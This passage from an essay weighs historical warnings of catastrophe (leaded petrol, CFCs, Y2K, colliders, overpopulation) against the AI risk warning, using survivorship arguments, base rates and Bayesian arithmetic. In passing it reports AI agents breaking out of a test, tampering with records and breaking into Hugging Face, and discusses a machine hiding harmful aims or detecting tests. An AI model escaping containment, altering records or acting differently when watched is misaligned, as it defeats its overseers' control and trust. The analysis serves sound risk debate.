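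Fame can also create patterns that do not exist. Suppose that there have been 100 warnings, 50 true and 50 false, and that half of each kind got a lot of publicity. Publicity then has nothing to do with truth. But people tend to write books about loud warnings that came to nothing and quiet ones that proved right, because these make the best stories. Say that writers record all 25 warnings in each of those two groups, and only 5 of the 25 in each of the others:

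| | True, recorded | False, recorded | Share true among those recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud warnings | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Quiet warnings | 25 | 5 | 83% |

Ignored and publicised prophets were each right half the time, but a reader of these books would conclude that the ignored ones were usually right and the publicised ones usually wrong. This discrepancy is a reason to trust Mazur's finding about hype over the impression left by *Silent Spring* or Y2K, and to doubt any rule drawn from Clarke and Eddy's ignored prophets.

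Mazur's sample is better, but it covers only alarms that reached the news, so Henderson's private 1925 letter about leaded petrol would not have qualified on its own. A reviewer for the library journal *Choice* pointed out that no comparable study exists of warnings that were ignored, got little publicity and later proved true. Nobody has counted the quiet warnings that proved false either, and they probably far outnumber the ones that proved true.

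People who argue about AI risk have asked for a better dataset of past predictions that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. For each prediction, it would record whether several people working on the technology shared the fear and whether the argument could have stood up to criticism at the time. One proposal was to spend up to $20,000 on it, but nobody seems to have published such a dataset.

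A good study would have to start from old sources rather than remembered cases. Researchers could read every issue of certain newspapers and technical journals from years such as 1925, 1950 and 1975, and record each warning they found. One group could then code the warnings' features while another separately judged the outcomes. This would fix most of the problems with the table above, including hindsight. But the study could not include a warning of human extinction that proved right, since nobody would have survived to record it. Such warnings can appear in a historical list only as false alarms, averted or unresolved, however well founded some of them were.

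## What past warnings imply about AI risk

The people warning about AI and their evidence have both changed since 1951, so the table scores the AI warning at four dates, using the same features as for the nine earlier cases. "Disputed" means a careful reader could defend either yes or no.

| Date and main warners | Trained in the field | Post | Against most experts | Cause measured | Gave a number or date | Opponents had much to lose | Searching rebuttal |
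|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1970: Turing, Wiener, Good | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2000–2014: Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2014–2023: Russell, Hinton, Bengio | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No |
| 2026: staff of AI companies, with academics | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No |

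Whether the people warning about AI had the relevant training is disputed. Turing, Hinton and the staff of AI companies understood the machines, but their warning also concerns whether a machine could defeat people who resisted it. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA similarly scored "partly" because they could splice genes but knew little about epidemics. The 2014–2023 row has a "yes" for a number or date because Hinton predicted in 2023 that machines would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years.

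Whether anyone has measured the cause matters more, because this separated right warnings from wrong ones fairly well. Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air before Molina and Rowland warned about them. An AI catastrophe would require machines that can overpower people and that pursue goals people did not intend. Researchers have measured a fast rise in AI ability, and AI agents have broken into computers outside their tests. Nobody has measured a machine that can overpower humanity, because none exists. Ehrlich also had good figures for population growth, one of the conditions for the famine he predicted, but his forecast failed because of the other conditions.

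The five warnings that proved right all lacked a thorough rebuttal, and so does the warning about AI, but this similarity is only weak evidence that the AI warning is right. A manager who doubted the Y2K fault could have set a computer's clock forward and seen what happened. Nobody can run a comparable test on a superintelligent machine, so a thorough rebuttal would be missing whether or not the danger is real.

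Between 2000 and 2014, the warning about AI looked much like Drexler's warning about nanomachines. It came from partly trained people, who offered no measurements and gave no date. By 2026 it looked more like the warning about CFCs, though the claim had hardly changed. These features depend on how much people know at the time, so a true warning can score badly on them when it comes early.

The table also leaves out how much harm each warning predicted. All five warnings that proved right described harm that most people would survive. Three others predicted the collapse of society or the end of life on Earth. Of these, the Y2K and collider warnings were wrong, and the nanomachine warning is unresolved. Sceptics about AI risk rely mainly on this pattern, and they have many more examples of it.

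### A century of failed prophecies

Civilisation has outlasted many warnings of catastrophe. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards nuclear war, adding, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Mueller lists these among many similar predictions. In his Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor adds fears of worldwide radioactive fallout, exhausted minerals and poisonous pollution.

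A list of failed predictions can be padded, and on its own it is weak evidence about the next case. Landau-Taylor strengthens the argument by explaining why such predictions would spread even if they were false. In this account, thinkers first show, usually with sound reasoning, that some trend would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then describe how this could happen within a decade or two, using much weaker assumptions. Journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, though nobody has formally refuted the prediction.

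If this is how such predictions arise, a frightening one with famous supporters will appear about as often when the danger is small as when it is large, so its appearance is almost no evidence of danger. This is a better argument than "they were wrong before" because it identifies a fault in the process that produces the predictions.

The argument is a reason to give less weight to prestige and vivid stories, but it does not apply to measurements. Landau-Taylor accepts this and writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His main complaint about AI is that the people warning about it leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". He wrote in April 2026, before the September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others estimated how fast AI could speed up its own development. Those estimates partly answer his complaint, but they are much weaker evidence that people would lose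 control.

Some of the listed warnings have also not been proved wrong. Baldwin's forecast was tested by the Second World War, in which cities burned but civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's reckoning, that war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. But the claim that a large nuclear war would destroy civilisation is untested, because no such war has happened. Landau-Taylor says experts have no widely accepted case for it, though a 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Morgenthau was wrong that nobody could prevent a nuclear war, but that does not show that such a war would have been survivable.

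A change in what people fear is even weaker evidence. Wakefield (2026) writes in *Frontier Panic* that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. Forecasts of warming remained roughly accurate while public attention moved elsewhere.

### What survivorship explains

One common reply is that nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of human extinction. *Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering sceptics, points out that such a prediction can come true only once. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* goes further and argues that people are bound to underestimate the risk because only survivors make estimates. It cites the "anthropic shadow", a term that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use for the catastrophes that cannot appear in anyone's past.

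*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains a simple model of the effect. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q the chance that people survive it if it does. Among all the possible histories that still have people in them, the share that includes a catastrophe is:

P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, the formula gives about 9 per cent. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore estimate the risk at less than a fifth of its true size. If nobody can survive, the formula gives zero however likely the catastrophe is, so a record without one is no evidence about the size of the risk.

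But the effect almost disappears for disasters that most people would live through. With the same 50 per cent risk and a 90 per cent chance of survival, the formula gives 47 per cent. If Europe had been ruined as Baldwin warned, there would still have been historians on other continents, and if famine had killed hundreds of millions in the 1970s, billions would have survived to record it. Most of the predictions on the sceptics' list are of this kind, so survivorship cannot explain why they failed.

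The lack of near misses is another problem for the reply. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and none has. This is good evidence about dangers that vary widely in scale, such as wars and epidemics. It is weaker evidence about AI because, as Bostrom argued, a machine that understood its situation might do nothing harmful until it could overpower humanity. In that case, few partial disasters would come before one that killed everyone.

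Philosophers also disagree about whether the anthropic shadow biases estimates at all. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that it does not. A story by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why someone might think so. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that past dangers were small.

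People who accept the anthropic shadow would answer that they can only ever find themselves alive, so they can't infer anything about the risk from their survival. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoided this problem for colliders by using the ages of planets instead of the Earth's survival. There is no similar evidence for AI, because nobody can observe how AI has turned out on other planets.

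Even if the shadow is real, it only makes a clean record less reassuring. It gives no positive reason to believe any particular warning.

A related complaint, made in *AI risk and survivorship bias*, is that people who cite foolish old fears pick only technologies that turned out to be safe, and so assume what they set out to prove. This is fair when somebody cites the fear of trains and omits leaded petrol. It does not apply to Mueller, who writes about predictions that civilisation would end, because he has not left out any that came true.

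### Averted harms and expert support

*Memetic Judo #1* includes a short list by Will Petillo of doomsday claims that many relevant experts supported. He calls fears of overpopulation false, and the ozone and nuclear warnings true but averted. He thinks the climate change warnings would probably come true without action, but that the threat has probably been mostly averted. He concludes from these cases that warnings with strong expert support usually describe real threats to human existence, and that people should assume by default that the threat from AI is real.

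The list has only four cases, and Petillo says he compiled it from memory. The ozone case is the best, because the treaty probably prevented a far larger loss of ozone. But Molina and Rowland warned of more skin cancer, and nobody has shown that unlimited CFCs would have killed everyone. The climate scientists forecast temperatures. Both warnings were right about serious harm, but neither was about extinction.

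Nuclear war is the closest match. Governments built telephone links, signed treaties and came through several near-misses, so fear of the bomb plausibly helped to keep the peace. Mueller himself endorses a line from a *New York Times* editorial, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If he is right, some of the prophecies on his list may have failed partly because people listened to them. This would defend those who warned of what would happen unless people acted, but not Morgenthau, who said nothing could be done, or Ehrlich, who said the same of famine.

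In the nine cases, warnings that agreed with expert opinion did no better than those that went against it. Warnings did better when they had support from people who had measured the cause, but that was because of the measurements rather than the support. Expert support for warnings about AI is also weaker than it sounds. Many prominent researchers think the risk of extinction deserves attention, but the typical respondent in the 2023 survey thought extinction was unlikely.

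Landau-Taylor and *Memetic Judo #1* both argue that the damage technology can do has grown, from swords to gunpowder to hydrogen bombs, so a risk that was absent in 1918 may exist now. This weakens any simple appeal to the past. Landau-Taylor adds that this growth does not show whether the danger is five years away or five hundred.

### Six sets of past cases

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses six sets of past cases. For each set, it estimates the chance of human extinction, the share of the world's resources that AI might control, or both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly everything a human mind can, and the paper focuses on versions that do it better.

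These are his estimates of extinction over 50 years. The sixth set, governments and large companies, appears only in his estimates of control.

| Set of past cases | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable species appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions that might have looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
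| Accidents with AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |

His overall range for extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The ordinary average is about 4 per cent, and the geometric average is about 0.03 per cent. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric average treats a tenfold difference as equally important anywhere on the scale. For example, the ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 is about 5 per cent, but the geometric average is about 0.3 per cent. Neither kind of average is the correct one, and the choice between them changes his result more than a hundredfold.

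The highest estimates come from animal extinctions. About half of the species of large land animals died out after people arrived, although scientists still argue about how much the climate contributed. Freitas-Groff also notes that people are one of eight living species of great ape, and that the other seven seem to have wiped out nothing. Dividing the estimate by eight gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by all 450 primate species gives 0.1 per cent. The right divisor depends on whether superhuman AI would be like a typical clever animal or like the cleverest one. The warning is about the second, which favours the undivided figure. However, that figure may be too high, because people would design the AI, whereas the animals that died out did not design people.

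In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent of the large animals went extinct, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff likens this pattern to the fear that AI might improve too suddenly for people to adapt.

The estimate from past inventions shows what can be learned from a record with no disasters in it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay, repeats the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but calls this only mild comfort. Few people would bet their lives on a coin that had landed safely nine times. Freitas-Groff begins by assuming nothing about the risk except that it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, using a standard statistical rule. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the rule gives the next one a risk of:

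1 ÷ (2n + 2)

His figures imply 9 broad categories of threatening invention, or 81 separate inventions. The rule gives a risk of 5 per cent if we count categories and 0.6 per cent if we count inventions. Even if the true risk were 40 per cent per category, nine escapes in a row would happen about 1 per cent of the time, so nine escapes are only weak evidence that the risk is low. He suspects that these estimates are too high, because they start from an even chance and ignore everything else people know.

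His figures for control are much higher, from 5 to 60 per cent with averages of 16 to 26, and he was surprised that they exceed the figures for extinction by so much. But they measure several different things: the share of land that people use, the share of GDP that governments spend, the share of work that machines could automate, and the chance that an invention transforms society. American voters let their governments spend about 44 per cent of GDP but can vote those governments out. A machine that does half the world's work under human orders has not taken control from anyone. The figures suggest that AI will probably have a great influence on the world, but they don't show a 20 per cent chance of permanently losing control of it.

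Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and invites readers to change his weights. He concludes only that risks in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, are compatible with history, while a probability well above 50 percent requires a very particular choice of cases.

### Two questions with different starting points

The record of past warnings supports different starting estimates for different questions. Mazur judged 18 of his 31 health alarms valid, so someone might start by giving a new alarm a 58 per cent chance of identifying a real hazard. No technology ended civilisation in the same century, so someone might start with a near-zero chance that a new one will. A hazard can be real without ending civilisation, as with thalidomide, which injured thousands of children.

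One way to see the size of the gap is to calculate how much evidence it would take to reach a given level of confidence. Evidence has a strength of 5 if it is five times as likely to turn up when the warning is true as when it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the strength gives the new odds. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, so evidence of strength 19 brings them to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent.

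| Question and starting point | Strength needed to reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard real? 18 of 31 (58%) | Already higher | Already higher | 6.5 |
| Did civilisation end? None of 9 (5%) | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| Did civilisation end? None of 81 (0.6%) | 18 | 163 | 1,467 |

The last two rows use Freitas-Groff's counts of inventions, so they inherit his doubts about what to count.

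In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and tampered with records. Suppose the chance of such an event happening by now was 60 per cent if AI is on course to escape human control, and 20 per cent if it is not. These numbers are invented, but they allow for the possibility that careless security was to blame. The event would then be three times as likely if AI is on course to escape control. Someone who had put the probability of that at 5 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent, and someone who had put it at 0.6 per cent should raise it to about 2 per cent. Three more pieces of equally strong evidence would raise the first estimate to about 81 per cent, but only if each was independent of the others. A second breakout caused by the same careless security would add much less.

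On this arithmetic, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade can be reached without ignoring the failed prophecies. It needs evidence of strength 2 from the higher starting point and 18 from the lower, and people can argue about whether that evidence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, and reaching 99 per cent takes evidence of strength nearly 1,900 even from the higher starting point. They can fairly reject these starting points, because their claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, which most past inventions resemble only loosely. But they then need an argument that is strong enough without them.

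People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. AI systems already help criminals commit fraud, so the hazard is real in Mazur's sense, but that is no reason to use 58 per cent as a starting estimate of the probability of extinction. The survival of civilisation so far is also no reason to expect AI to be harmless.

### Whether any past case fits

All these starting points assume that AI is comparable to something in the past. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

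Neither AI nor an asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but the risk from asteroids is easier to estimate. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to how often it happens and how much dust it throws up. Scientists can therefore extrapolate from the record to impacts that nobody has seen. No accepted theory connects a chatbot's small failures to the loss of human control in the same way.

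Forecasters have no past cases or theory to work from, so they rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while people with strong records of forecasting other things gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

A good track record is not enough to decide which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent track record.

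This is a strong case against precise numbers, including Freitas-Groff's. He answers that comparisons with past cases should start a discussion rather than end it, and that it is useful to see which cases a person must choose to get a high or low figure. The apes and mammoths show that he is right, but this means his exercise is a way to find out what people disagree about, not a measurement of the risk.

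The objection applies equally to the sceptics. If no past case resembles AI, nobody can use Baldwin's and Ehrlich's failed warnings to show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this mistake about the probability, but they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. That is also a claim about the size of an unknown risk, and it needs its own evidence.

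### Who has to prove what

The collider laboratories could answer their critics with a calculation based on cosmic rays. The calculation had flaws, but physicists who disliked the first reviews could examine the argument and check the published figures.

AI companies have nothing similar for superintelligence, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning it. Companies can argue that today's systems are too weak to be dangerous, or that their controls would contain a dangerous one. The first argument becomes less reassuring with every new model. The second has to account for the chance that the controls are faulty, as they were in July, when agents that OpenAI meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

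Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, not on the companies, because a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good rule when the people taking a risk are the ones who would suffer from it. But the people living near Brookhaven had not agreed to be part of an experiment, and most people alive have not agreed to the development of superintelligence.

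Critics of leaded petrol carried the whole burden of proof, and it took them about 50 years to hold the companies to Kehoe's promise to stop selling it if it was shown to be dangerous. Such a promise would be worthless for a harm that nobody survives, because the proof would arrive too late. AI companies, like the lead industry, also control much of the data that critics would need, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show.

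The opposite rule fails too, since nobody can prove that a technology is harmless. Governments can also do damage by acting on a false warning, as India's did in response to warnings about overpopulation. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might delay medicines, and enforcing it could require extensive surveillance.

It seems more reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on what each side wants to do. A government should need little evidence to make a company show its safety tests to outside inspectors, and much more to ban the research. A company should need a stronger case to build a system that might escape control than to sell better translation software. It should also have to provide the evidence that only it has.

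The molecular biologists divided the burden of proof in roughly this way in 1974. They accepted it for two kinds of experiment, which they paused, and went on with the rest. Researchers later helped to meet that burden by feeding altered bacteria to mice. AI developers could likewise name in advance the results that would let them continue, but good behavior in a test would not be enough if the system might have detected that it was being tested.
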